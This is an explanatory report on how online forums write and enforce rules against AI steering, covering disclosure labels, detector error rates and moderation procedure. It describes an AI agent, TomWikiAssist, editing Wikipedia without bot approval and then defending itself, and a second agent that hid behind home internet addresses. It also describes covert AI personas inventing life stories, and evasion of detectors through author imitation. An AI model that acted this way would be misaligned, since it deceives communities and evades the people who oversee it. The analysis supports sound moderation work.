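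It's less clear whether the display changed behaviour, because Smith and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not what they did afterwards. Of the 1,927 messages they analysed from participants who had the display, about 40 per cent showed no resistance, 28 per cent disputed the advice and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives. They did not analyse the other participants' messages in this way, so nobody can tell whether the display made people argue back more.

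This display had a large effect, whereas warnings about biased writing assistants failed. One possible reason is that the display identified a particular phrase and aim, while the earlier warnings were general. A chatbot's advice also stays separate from the user's own words, while a writing assistant's suggestions become part of them. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so they can't tell which helped.

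The experiment also had participants talk only to manipulative chatbots, so general distrust would have protected them as well as careful judgement. A display that wrongly flagged good advice might lead people to reject that advice, and this experiment cannot show how often that would happen.

The display took its tags from a plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply, naming the tactic and the hidden aim. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model's labels barely matched theirs (kappa 0.01 to 0.11). A community could require its own facilitator to supply a plan, but an operator running covert accounts has no reason to supply one.

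Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 users of an early version and found that they rarely used a permanent panel beside the chat and were overwhelmed by the amount of information in it, but read the tags directly under the replies. A long list of omitted comments next to a summary might also go unused. The studies of summaries didn't test this, since Cunningham and colleagues evaluated the summaries and not how readers would use such a list. Lee and Lee's suggestion that group chats show which agents share a memory or sources is also untested.

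*Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a controlled experiment with a different kind of display, meant for people who write a chatbot's instructions. Before they start chatting, it shows them a prediction of the personality their prompt will produce. The experiment examined how well people could predict the chatbot's behaviour, how they revised their designs and how much they trusted it. It did not examine whether the display protected anyone from persuasion.

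The display by Smith and colleagues had to protect only one person in one session with one chatbot. In a forum thread, other members may reply to a manipulative post and repeat its framing before anyone opens the explanation under the tag. Their replies would carry no tag, and later readers would take them for independent opinions.

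## What exactly should a community forbid?

A community can limit AI steering with four kinds of rule. An authorship rule forbids text that an AI system wrote. A disclosure rule allows AI text as long as people declare it. A conduct rule bans certain acts, such as inventing a life history, whether a person or an AI system does them. An influence rule limits how far an AI system may push outcomes in one direction. On the Mill Lane forum, the four rules might be "no AI-written comments", "label AI-written comments", "no invented witnesses" and "the facilitator may not shift support by more than three points".

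Before adopting any of these rules, a community should ask whether members can understand it, whether anyone could show that someone had broken it, what harmless use it would forbid, and what steering it would miss.

Members can't follow an unwritten rule. Before August 2026, the main code repository of the Rust programming language had no published rule on AI-written contributions, although it had received dozens of them. Moderators could point only to a general permission to reject burdensome contributions, and enforcement was inconsistent, according to Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026). Conflicting guidance causes similar trouble. In *the case for banning chatgp* (2025), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, members complained that according to one page, moderators would probably remove AI answers, but in practice the answers seemed acceptable if the poster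 identified them.

### What Reddit's communities have chosen

Most communities had no AI rule two years after ChatGPT appeared. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) followed 227,737 English-language subreddits from July 2023 to November 2024. The share with a published AI rule doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent overall, and rose from 8.4 to 17.1 per cent among the largest 1 per cent of subreddits. These figures are two years old and leave out anything moderators wrote outside the official rules field.

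Lloyd and colleagues then had a language model sort 4,458 AI rules into categories, after checking its labels against their own. About 55 per cent of the rules banned AI outright, 24 per cent banned it with exceptions, and 18 per cent required disclosure. A rule could fall into more than one category.

Few of these communities seem to have written their rules to prevent steering. About 57 per cent of the rules concerned images or art, and only 7 per cent mentioned text. The most common stated reason was low quality, at 13 per cent, while fewer than 2 per cent of rules described AI content as misleading. Social support communities were less likely than others to have an AI rule. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that members of these communities may already agree about AI, since communities tend to write rules after an incident exposes a disagreement. But invented personal stories could do particular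 harm in a support group, and the lack of a rule may only mean that members haven't yet discovered any such stories.

The right rule also depends on what a community is for. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes creative subreddits that ban AI images, others that set quotas such as one AI post per user per week, and r/aianimeart, which accepts only AI images. r/aiArt forbids members from questioning whether someone made an image with AI.

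### Banning AI text

Hacker News, a technology forum run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, has had this authorship rule in its guidelines since March 2026: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans."

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that prohibits using a large language model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's suggestions for improving their own writing if they review them and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from other Wikipedias, under separate guidance. The previous guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, covered only new articles written from scratch.

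Within days, Wikipedia's editors seem to have narrowed the exception for editing. On 23 March, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quoted it as allowing a model to suggest "refinements". Four days later, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (Boing Boing, 2026) quoted a version that allowed only "basic copyedits". The change shows how hard it is to define where editing ends.

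A ban on generated comments is easy to understand, but a ban on "AI-edited" ones is much less clear. One Hacker News member, edanm, asked whether getting synonyms from an AI system would count. Breaches of either ban are also hard to prove. Wikipedia's guideline notes that some people naturally write like a language model, and it requires evidence beyond writing style before anyone imposes sanctions.

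Wikipedia's ban also serves a different purpose from Hacker News's. Wikipedia bans AI text because it tends to violate the encyclopedia's content policies, for example by making claims that the cited sources don't support. The ban applies to articles. Wikipedia separately handles talk pages, where editors argue about what an article should contain, so an AI system that tried to steer one of those arguments would not break the article guideline.

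Neither ban covers steering that leaves people to choose their own words. A biased writing assistant can shift the attitudes even of people who accept none of its suggestions, and what they then write would comply with a ban on AI text. That ban would also allow a comment whose author got every argument from a chatbot but wrote the comment themselves, and it would allow fifteen fake supporters if the operator wrote all their posts by hand.

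### Should readers care who wrote it?

Many people object that a community should judge ideas by their content. *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, a Hacker News comment, argues that it is a fallacy to dismiss a good argument because of where it came from. It also argues that drawing the line at AI editing is arbitrary, because people already use spell-checkers, thesauruses and friends who proofread. It adds that the ban favours native English speakers over good engineers who don't write English fluently, and that a rule against shallow comments would address the real problem.

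The argument about content is right for claims readers can check, such as claims about the county's accident records for Mill Lane, but not for testimony, because a report of a near miss is evidence only if somebody saw it.

Moderators at LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, think testimony includes much more than eyewitness reports. When they announced their March 2026 policy, they argued that readers use a text to learn what its author believes and how firmly. If someone asks an author why they are so confident of a claim, "a language model wrote that sentence, and I'm not that confident after all" is a poor answer. The moderators distrust AI editing as well as AI drafting because small rewordings and added qualifiers can change the meaning without the author noticing.

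A member may sincerely say "I stand by every word" about an AI-edited comment that overstates their view. The distortions that Röttger and colleagues measured in AI-assisted opinions support this worry. LessWrong's moderators also report that experienced members misjudge whether AI-edited text still says what they mean, though less often than new members do.

The objection that a ban on AI editing limits access is harder to answer. A person with a disability may find typing slow or painful, and a resident who speaks little English may be unable to join the discussion without AI. The moderator dang replied that Hacker News included "AI-edited" in its rule to protect such people, because he had often seen members abused for sounding like a machine after they used ChatGPT to fix their grammar. He said the moderators would apply the rule cautiously and follow its spirit.

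This reply is good advice for someone whose English is imperfect but clear, and who may not realise how readers will react to a polished version. It is much weaker advice for someone who can't write the comment without help. The abuse comes from other members, but the ban puts the burden of preventing it on the victims. A rule against accusing people of using AI in a thread would put that burden on the accusers. One member, BeetleB, wished for this rule and pointed out that moderators notice only the AI editing that goes badly. BeetleB sometimes dictates comments because of health problems, and readers presumably can't tell which ones.

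A cautious moderator can make exceptions, but a newcomer who reads the guideline doesn't know that. Conscientious members who would have used AI harmlessly are the most likely to follow the guideline strictly.

Another argument for authorship rules is about effort. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put in effort so that others don't have to clean up after them. A person who posts a thousand words they spent ten seconds producing breaks that contract even if every word is true. LessWrong tried to measure effort directly in its 2025 policy, with a guideline of at least one minute of work per 50 words of AI-assisted text, but only the author could know whether they had spent the time.

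### Requiring a label

The Zurich accounts broke a disclosure rule on r/ChangeMyView. Such a rule lets second-language writers use the AI tools they need, while still covering personas such as the invented trauma counsellor.

Members still need to know how much AI help they must declare, and LessWrong has one of the more detailed answers. It counts text as "LLM output" if a model wrote it, even if a person then edited it, or if a person wrote it and a model then substantially edited it. Members must put such text in a marked block that names the model. Text that a model only lightly edited needs no block, and neither do facts or arguments that members found with a model's help and then put into their own words. LessWrong doesn't define "substantially", except to say that its moderators will know it when they see it.

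Neel Nanda, a researcher who posts on the site, wrote that he often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it in his own style, and edits the result. He read the policy as requiring him to mark several of his popular posts as AI text, which he expected readers to see as a signal to skip them. The moderators answered that light editing after dictation was fine and that none of those posts needed a block. Nanda suggested rewording the rule. Until the moderators reword it, authors have to read the comments under the announcement to find out what the policy means.

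People also over-report and under-report their own AI use. The EA Forum (2026), a site for people interested in doing good effectively, tried requiring authors to disclose it themselves. Some added needless notices after using AI only for research, and readers complained about having to skip past them. Others posted low-effort AI text with a notice claiming they had substantially edited it. In July 2026, the forum therefore began assigning labels automatically with a detector, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The results range from no label to "~Entirely AI Written".

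A truthful label doesn't make the content honest, however. Willison recalls AI accounts that Meta ran in Facebook groups, one of which claimed to have a child in a New York programme for gifted pupils. The posts were clearly labelled as Meta AI's, so they would have met a simple disclosure rule, even though the child didn't exist. The results of Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that labels won't cancel the effect of a good argument repeated in every thread.

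### Forbidding particular acts

Conduct rules that predate language models can cover their misuse. On the EA Forum, a person who feeds popular posts to a model and publishes its replies to build a reputation would face a ban under the rules against spam. A town forum might similarly forbid members to invent experiences, endorse their own posts from a second account, or hide that someone is paying them to take a side.

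Members can understand a conduct rule without knowing anything about AI, and moderators can enforce it without proving who wrote a comment. If an account gives contradictory life histories, its owner should have to explain them whether a person or a machine wrote the posts. If the forum's records show that two supporters of a proposal share a login, their prose style is irrelevant. The rule also doesn't become outdated when models learn to write more like people.

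A carelessly worded rule against deception can catch harmless behaviour. A woman describing domestic abuse may open a second account so that her husband can't find the post, and may change her job and her children's ages for the same reason. A rule against all second accounts and false details would forbid both. The rule should therefore ban people only from using two accounts in the same discussion and from inventing details to win an argument.

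The main gap in conduct rules is that AI can influence a discussion without breaking them. An undisclosed AI account could argue for the same side in 5,000 threads, using sound, sourced arguments and never claiming to be anyone in particular. A biased summary or a slanted writing assistant wouldn't break the rules either, since nobody has lied or posted twice.

Some communities hold a person responsible for what an AI does. Under the part of LessWrong's 2025 policy that still applies, an AI agent may type and submit a post only if a human puts substantial thought into it and vouches for the result. The post's primary author must also be an existing human account. The policy makes one exception, for an agent that has little-known information and believes that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. In all other cases, moderators have a person they can question about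 a post and, if necessary, ban.

### Limiting the effect itself

An influence rule addresses steering most directly, because it applies to the steering itself, whatever caused it. It could cover a facilitator that has neutral instructions but still shifts money between charities, or a summary that repeatedly omits the same objection.

A limit of three points on how far a system may shift support is hard to enforce because it is hard to prove that a system has exceeded it. The 208 groups per arm calculated earlier give an 80 per cent chance of telling a shift of 5.5 points from zero. To show that the shift exceeds the limit, a forum has to tell 5.5 from 3, a gap of only 2.5 points. The same formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 400/2.5², or about 1,004 groups in each arm. Making the operator prove compliance doesn't help much, because even if the system had no effect, the operator would need about 700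 groups in each arm for the same chance of showing that it shifts support by less than three points.

A numerical limit would also be hard for members to follow. It could forbid a labelled bot that changed people's minds by posting accurate accident records, yet allow a system that pushed people in opposite directions, because those effects cancelled out on average.

Influence rules make more sense for a company that runs the same facilitator in thousands of discussions. The company has the data for the test, and a community could demand the results before installing the system. Moderators of a single forum couldn't currently enforce an influence rule.

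### Who made the rule

At Hacker News, the moderators decide what to forbid. In 2025, dang wrote that the site had never allowed generated comments or bots, apart from one account that posts hiring threads. But dang was reluctant to add this to the guidelines because the area was still changing and members were handling the problem well without a formal rule. The moderators added the rule the following year, and the main discussion followed. A thread by usefulposter, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, had 4,102 points and 1,582 comments within about a day. The points suggest wide approval of the rule, but nobody voted on whether it should cover "AI-edited" comments, which was one of the things members objected to.

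Wikipedia's editors voted to ban AI-generated content by 44 to 2, according to Gadget Review's *Wikipedia Editors Fire Back at AI Slop with AI-Generated Content Ban*, or by 40 to 2, according to Quartz's *wikipedia editors ban ai generated articles*. Either margin is remarkable for a group that had argued about the subject for months. According to an extract in The Living Library, Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, had doubted it would pass because editors had been so divided before. Fatigue may partly explain the result, since 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about AI text were overwhelming editors. Lebleu also worried about agents that can edit around the clock. A suspected agent, TomWikiAssist, had written several articles earlier that month.

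The two exceptions may also have helped. Adair quotes an influential editor, Barkeep49, who praised the guideline for recognising that the models have uses, and another, David Lovett, who liked its spirit but wanted it stricter. Some forty people are a tiny share of Wikipedia's editors, and those who join policy debates probably care more than most. But any editor could have taken part, and editors can change the text again by the same process.

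The people who run LessWrong wrote its policy, and one of their moderators published a partial dissent below it. The moderator was more worried about what AI text would do to the site's culture, and wanted the blocks containing it to look like quotations so that skimming readers wouldn't mistake them for the main text. The site's owners can act faster than a vote would allow, and they can build the tools a rule needs, such as these blocks. But they then have to negotiate with respected authors who first see the rule when it is finished.

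No study has compared how well members obey AI rules made in these different ways. Lloyd and colleagues cite earlier research in which rules changed behaviour by clarifying what a community expects, even without effective enforcement. If that holds for AI rules, members' acceptance matters a great deal, because moderators will miss much AI use. A small forum would do well to let members vote on the rules, but only after moderators have tested the wording on difficult cases.

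### A model rule for the town forum

Some rules already mix the types. *Policy for LLM (AI) Use*, from web-platform-tests, a shared set of tests for web browsers, allows contributors to write code with AI and encourages them to disclose significant use. But people should write the main text of discussions themselves. Any AI text there needs a label and must normally go in a collapsible section.

The Mill Lane forum has no code to review, and its members are arguing about their own street. It could combine disclosure and conduct as follows:

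> Speak for yourself, and use only one account in any discussion. You may use a pseudonym. You are responsible for everything you post, including anything AI wrote. You may use AI to correct spelling and grammar, take dictation or look things up, but tag your comment "AI-assisted" if AI translated it, or wrote or reworded whole sentences. With or without AI, don't invent a person or an experience to support your case, and don't hide that someone is paying or directing you to take a side. Moderators may approve AI accounts that summarise threads, translate posts or answer questions about the forum. Each account must name its operator and publish its instructions. It may not vote or take a side, and its operator must respond if a member reports an error or omission. If you suspect a breach, tell the moderators, and don't accuse anyone in the thread. Members will vote by 1 October 2027 on whether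 to keep, change or drop this rule.

Translation and redrafting share one tag so that second-language writers don't have to say why they needed help. The review date matters because writing tools change quickly, and a boundary based on whole sentences may soon make little sense. The rule doesn't limit influence because the forum couldn't measure it.

### Six test cases

The table compares how four rules would treat six cases: the model rule, Hacker News's ban read literally, a rule that only requires labeling AI text, and a rule that only bans invented experiences and multiple accounts.

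| Case | Hacker News's ban | Label only | Conduct only | Model rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment translated by AI | Forbidden | Allowed with a label | Allowed | Allowed with a tag |
| Comment polished by AI | Forbidden | Allowed with a label | Allowed | Tag only if AI reworded whole sentences |
| Declared summary bot | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if moderators approve it |
| Covert persona | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
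| Biased writing assistant | Forbidden only if the writer uses its text | Allowed with a label | Allowed | Tag only if AI wrote whole sentences |
| Fifteen accounts, one operator | Forbidden only if AI writes the posts | Allowed with labels | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The model rule lets a resident who writes in Polish take part by posting an AI translation, which is the main reason to prefer it to a ban. But the tag still groups her with someone who asked a chatbot for an opinion and pasted the answer. Nanda made much the same complaint about LessWrong's blocks. The resident could post the Polish original underneath so that a bilingual neighbour could check it, but the rule shouldn't require this of people who already find writing hard.

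The polished comment shows that clause 2 has the weakest wording. Suppose an assistant corrects the spelling in five of the baker's six sentences and rewrites the other. Clause 2 requires a tag, although the comment is plainly hers. If the assistant instead changes "might" to "will" in every sentence, she needs no tag because it hasn't reworded a whole sentence, yet the comment now sounds far more certain than she is. A stricter rule would cover this case, but it would also make everyone tag ordinary corrections, and the EA Forum's experience suggests that readers would soon tire of the tags.

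Some communities already welcome declared summary bots. In the thread that usefulposter started, one member praised an official bot on r/ClaudeAI that summarises long discussions and updates the summary as comments arrive. Hacker News's wording would exclude such a bot unless the moderators made an exception, as they do for the hiring account. The model rule allows it, and residents can check its published instructions. But the bot could satisfy every clause and still cover unusual opinions less well, as the models that Zhu and colleagues tested did. Clause 4 helps only if the person whose point was left out reads the summary and complains.

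The covert persona breaks the model rule in several ways. The invented mother of Mill Lane isn't a person speaking for herself, and she never saw a near miss. She would still break the rule if an employee approved each of her comments, as the Zurich researchers did with theirs, because the clauses apply whether or not the account is automatic. The rule can't prevent such an account, just as r/ChangeMyView's rule didn't prevent the Zurich ones. But a written rule gives the community a settled basis for removing the account and complaining to whoever ran it.

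Fifteen accounts run by one operator break clause 1 if any two of them post in the same thread. The operator could comply by using one account in each of fifteen threads, but then no thread would have a false majority. An operator with money could instead pay fifteen real residents to post, but they would break clause 3 if they hid the payment. If a campaign group, such as a parents' association, sends its members a paragraph to post, the rule doesn't settle whether it has "directed" them. It probably hasn't if they already agreed and were free to refuse, but moderators who dislike the association might decide otherwise.

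The biased writing assistant defeats the rule almost completely. Suppose ten residents use the same browser, whose maker has instructed its assistant to favour road safety schemes. Some accept whole sentences and add the tag, which shows that AI helped but not which side it favoured. Others read the suggestions but type every word themselves, so they don't need the tag. None of the ten knows about the instruction, and none has lied, hidden a sponsor or used a second account, so they have no breach to report. If the forum supplied the assistant, members could add a clause requiring its operator to publish the instructions, but they can't require that of a browser company.

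## How can a community enforce its rule fairly?

When a writing assistant is biased, members have no breach to report. More often, though, moderators receive a report because a comment sounds machine-written, but nobody can say which part of the rule it breaks. They then have to decide what to do about an account that may well belong to an honest neighbour.

### From a report to an appeal

Suppose an account called Lanewatcher joins the Mill Lane forum and posts fourteen comments in two days, all in smooth, formal English and in favour of the closure. In one, the poster says he used to be the crossing guard outside the school. A member follows the model rule and reports the account privately.

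The moderator should first write down which clause Lanewatcher may have broken, because each clause needs different evidence. His style is weak evidence that AI wrote whole sentences he didn't tag. It doesn't help show whether he invented the job, but the moderator can look for contradictions in his comments and ask which years he worked there. Login records may show whether Lanewatcher is a member's second account.

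The moderator then sends him a private message that lists the comments and asks how he wrote them. A language model could write a fluent reply, so a good answer is little proof that he wrote the comments himself. But asking lets an honest member explain and makes a dishonest one commit to an account that someone can check. Asking for drafts would be less fair, since most people type comments straight into the box and have no drafts to show.

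Lanewatcher replies that he grew up in Portugal, dictates in Portuguese and has an AI system translate. He says he hadn't noticed the rule about tags. He names the head teacher who hired him, and she remembers him. The moderator adds the missing tags, sends him the rule and records the decision and the reasons. If he hadn't replied, the moderator could have hidden the comments until he did, a step that is easy to undo.

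If Lanewatcher objects, a moderator who had no part in the decision should review it. If the forum clears him, it should tell any members who had heard about the suspicion. A small forum will probably have to write this procedure itself. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Reddit and X, that described appeals when discussing the moderation of AI content, and neither explained how it handled appeals in AI cases in particular.

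How sure the moderators need to be depends on what they plan to do. A sanction does less expected harm than leaving the account alone if

p / (1 − p) > H / M

Here p is the probability that the account broke the rule, H is the harm of punishing an innocent member, and M is the harm of leaving a real breach unpunished. If a wrongful ban is ten times as bad as a missed covert account, the moderators should be at least 91 per cent sure (10/11) before they ban anyone. A private question does an innocent member very little harm, so a much weaker suspicion can justify it.

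### What a detector can prove

Many moderators would like software to estimate p, the probability that a text is AI-written. A detector scores each text and flags those above a threshold, but the share of flags that are correct also depends on how much of the forum's text is AI-written.

Suppose AI wrote 50 of a forum's 1,000 comments, and a detector catches 90 per cent of AI comments and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human ones. It will correctly flag 45 comments and wrongly flag 19 (2 per cent of 950), so about 70 per cent of its flags are right. If AI wrote only 10 of the comments, the same detector will correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 20, so more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

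A share of 5 per cent is realistic. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) gives about that figure for both Reddit and Wikipedia, though such estimates themselves usually depend on detectors.

The error rates are realistic too, at least for short texts. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on about 160 human passages of under 50 words, taken from product reviews, restaurant reviews, blogs and news, and on matching passages from each of four AI models. Pooled across genres, and weighted by the sample sizes that the percentages imply, the results show that GPTZero caught about 91 per cent of the AI passages and wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of the human ones. Pangram caught 98 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent. The table applies these rates to 1,000 comments.

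| Detector | Comments written by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 50 | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| Illustrative | 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| GPTZero | 50 | 45 | 23 | 66% |
| GPTZero | 10 | 9 | 24 | 27% |
| Pangram | 50 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Pangram | 10 | 10 | 12 | 45% |

Pangram's false-positive rate here is based on the equivalent of only two wrongly flagged human passages, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 4 per cent. The human passages also date from before 2020. People who have since picked up phrases from chatbots, or who let software fix their grammar, may set off a detector more often.

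Detectors are much more accurate on long texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran newer detectors on documents that averaged 751 words. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human documents, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts. A moderator can therefore trust a flag on a long essay far more than one on a three-line reply.

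However, a post that passes a detector may still be AI-written. The operators most worth catching are also the most likely to put effort into avoiding detection. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, had three models imitate particular authors after reading five samples of their work. Detectors missed between 10 and 18 per cent of these 500-word imitations, but almost none of the passages that the models wrote from a basic prompt.

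Even when a detector correctly flags a post as AI text, the post may not break the rule. *'Your AI Text is not Mine' (2026)* reports that false positives remain a major problem and depend heavily on what counts as AI text. In one of the collections that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edit changed a median of 2 per cent of the words, and the benchmark still counted the result as AI text. On Mill Lane, that edit would usually need no tag. A detector also can't show whether Lanewatcher asked for a translation or an opinion, whether he was ever a crossing guard, or whether he has a second account.

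### Setting the threshold and reading the whole account

Jabarian and Imas suggest that a community decide what false-positive rate it will tolerate, then adjust the detector's threshold to stay under it. At a cap of 0.5 per cent, a detector would wrongly flag about five of a forum's 950 human comments on average. In their full set of mostly longer passages, the detector Pangram kept to this cap without losing much ability to catch AI text, while the other detectors did worse under strict caps.

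To find its own false-positive rate, a forum can run the detector on comments from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Nearly every flag on these old comments must be a mistake. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used old web pages in this way because detector errors vary with language, length and type of site. A simple version of their correction is:

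AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of AI text caught − false-positive rate)

If the detector flags 2 per cent of the old comments and 6.4 per cent of new ones, and catches 90 per cent of AI text, the estimated share of new comments written by AI is (0.064 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 5 per cent. Moderators can use this estimate to judge how large the problem is, but not to identify which members are responsible.

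Scanning every comment also repeatedly exposes regular members to the risk of a false flag. If each human comment has a 2 per cent chance of being falsely flagged, someone who posts 100 comments a year has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false flag. The forum should therefore never punish anyone for a single flag. Suppose it checks twenty comments from each account and acts only when the detector flags at least five. If the errors were independent, this would wrongly catch about one person in 26,000.

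Repeated flags on one person's comments aren't independent. If a detector wrongly flags a comment because it is written in formal second-language English, it will probably flag that person's next comment for the same reason, so five flags could all come from the same error.

Still, research supports looking at accounts instead of single posts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on AI text that imitated real users, then tested them on real Twitter bots. They measured the chance that a detector rates a random AI text as more likely to be AI than a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One detector reached 0.72 on single posts, 0.97 with twenty posts per account and 0.99 with all of an account's posts. The covert accounts in the Zurich archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied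 posted about 46 comments each, well above the twenty that were enough for 0.97.

The Twitter bots were easy to detect because researchers had found them through messages that exposed them as bots. Newer bots may be harder to catch. Trokhymovych and colleagues say nobody should use their detectors for automatic bans, and a person should review any punishment.

A detector is more useful when there is already another reason for suspicion. If members report 1,000 comments and AI wrote 300 of them, the illustrative detector flags 270 correctly and 14 wrongly, so 95 per cent of its flags are right. This works only if the members and the detector don't make the same mistakes. If a member reports Lanewatcher for his formal English and the detector flags him for the same reason, the moderators have counted the same evidence twice.

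General-purpose models also create a privacy risk. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the username behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users from the text alone. A moderator who pastes in an anonymous account of domestic abuse and asks who or what wrote it might learn the author's main username. Accuracy was far lower for people whose writing the models had little exposure to, so most residents of Mill Lane are probably safe, but a moderator should still ask only whether AI wrote the text.

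### The agent that hadn't asked permission

Wikipedia's editors avoided most of these difficulties in March 2026 when they dealt with an AI agent called TomWikiAssist. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account began editing in the first week of the month, mainly on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several articles. Volunteers who check new articles thought the writing looked AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

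When asked, the account replied that it was an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude and admitted that it had no approval to run as a bot. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the agent defended this as a plausible reading of the rules. An administrator known as Chaotic Enby, whom ForkLog identifies as Ilyas Lebleu, blocked it for automated editing without prior approval. Lebleu also proposed Wikipedia's stricter guideline on AI text, but the block came before editors adopted that guideline and didn't depend on it.

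Wikipedia has long required permission for bots, most of which do dull work such as fixing links. The operator files a public request that explains what the bot will do, how often and on which pages. Other editors can ask questions or object. Experienced volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group usually allow a short trial, check the edits and then approve or reject the request. The operator remains responsible for what the bot does, and administrators can block a bot that runs without approval.

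Once the agent had admitted it was a bot, the editors only had to look for an approved request, and there wasn't one. They didn't need to show that its prose was machine-like or that its articles were wrong. Requiring approval also puts the work on the person who wants to run the bot. Without that requirement, volunteers would have to check each article before they could stop the next one.

Lebleu returned a few days after the block to ask about the account's purpose. The agent answered at length on its own talk page, which blocked accounts can normally still edit, and named the person it said was its operator. It then posted a complaint there about an editor who had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and had tried to shut it down with a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features. Since it couldn't file a formal complaint while blocked, it asked an uninvolved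 editor to file one. Administrators responded by removing its access to the talk page.

After Wikipedia blocked it, the agent wrote about the episode elsewhere. It accepted that it had made many edits without seeking approval, and called the block "fair" in a blog post quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). But it argued that its edits were accurate, and it objected to questions about who had told it to make them. In another post, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it complained of being "interrogated about whether I was real enough" to choose its own topics. The operator later said that he "might have suggested" that it write about the episode, so these posts are poor evidence of what an agent would do unprompted.

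The editors' questions were reasonable, since somebody has to answer for an automated account. Their use of a shutdown string is harder to defend. The Wikipedian reports that the agent fell silent the first time an editor used the string but not the second, apparently because the operator had changed the code by then. Blocking the account was enough, because a test that the operator can disable so easily proves little, and this one also gave the agent something to complain about.

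The permission rule worked because the agent admitted it wasn't a person. If it had claimed to be one, the editors would have had to go back to judging its style and behaviour. An agent can also edit at a human pace, and some editors doubted that rules written for fast, high-volume bots would catch it. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and used the internet addresses of ordinary homes to hide. It admitted nothing, but editors blocked it for what it was doing to articles.

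Mill Lane's model rule already requires AI accounts to have moderators' approval, so an undeclared AI account breaks the rule from its first post, however good its arguments are.

### Who gets accused

Gilbert is a researcher and moderator on AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history. She reports that members increasingly accuse each other of being bots or using AI, and that the accused are rarely bots. One was a famous historian and longtime member. Many are people with disabilities or people learning English, especially from former Commonwealth countries.

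Members can't settle accusations of AI writing among themselves. In a Hacker News discussion about AI text, one member apologised for having replied at length to what he called a clearly AI-written comment. Its author replied that it wasn't AI-written. Neither could prove his or her claim, and the exchange was public. The moderator dang said in the same discussion that readers are becoming "allergic" to text that sounds like a language model. He also said that having the rule and enforcing it are separate questions. He plans to ask members for a reason when they flag a post, with suspected AI writing as one of the choices. This would at least give them an alternative to accusing someone in a comment.

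AskHistorians removes every public accusation, which protects the accused from other members but not from the moderators. Gilbert admits that her team has sometimes banned real people as bots. The forum's policy permits some AI use and includes an appeal, but she has still seen people leave after a false accusation. An appeal can restore an account, but it may not persuade the person to come back, and a newcomer with no friends on the forum is the least likely to try. Moderators should therefore question the accused before banning them wherever they can, and count the decisions they reverse. If most reversals involve second-language writers, the moderators are relying too much on style.

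All of this takes time. If the moderators spent ten minutes on each of the 64 flags in the first example, they would spend almost eleven hours, three of them on innocent people. Kumari, in *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities*, reports that community moderators, who are volunteers, made more than 52 per cent of all removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025. *The Gray Area* (2026) cites an estimate that their work is worth at least $3.4 million a year to Reddit.

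Tired moderators may also be less fair. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) found that human removal decisions were generally fair, but warned that more work could increase moderators' bias. It suggested giving more of the work to software, and cited a system that detects close to 90 per cent of the comments human moderators would remove. That could help with insults and spam, but it would help less with suspected AI text, because software that copies moderators' past decisions would also copy their false accusations.

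AskHistorians saves some of this effort with another rule, which requires answers to be thorough, so moderators can remove a shallow AI answer for being shallow. The Mill Lane forum can't require the same thoroughness, since residents shouldn't have to write an essay to object to a road closure.

### When moderators can't sort the accounts

Moderators sometimes can't tell honest accounts from dishonest ones. Companies selling peptides and hormone treatments were behind the planted posts on r/biohackers. TechSpot reports that many of the accounts had been "warmed up" with ordinary-looking histories, and that some belonged to real people whom companies had paid. One moderator worried about punishing members who meant no harm.

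In 2026 the moderators instead banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement and moved all discussion of them into weekly threads. The limit applies equally to paid posters and honest members, so the moderators don't have to accuse anyone. They also have only one thread a week to watch. A brand mention in that thread probably attracts less attention than a popular standalone post would, though nobody has published a measurement of this.

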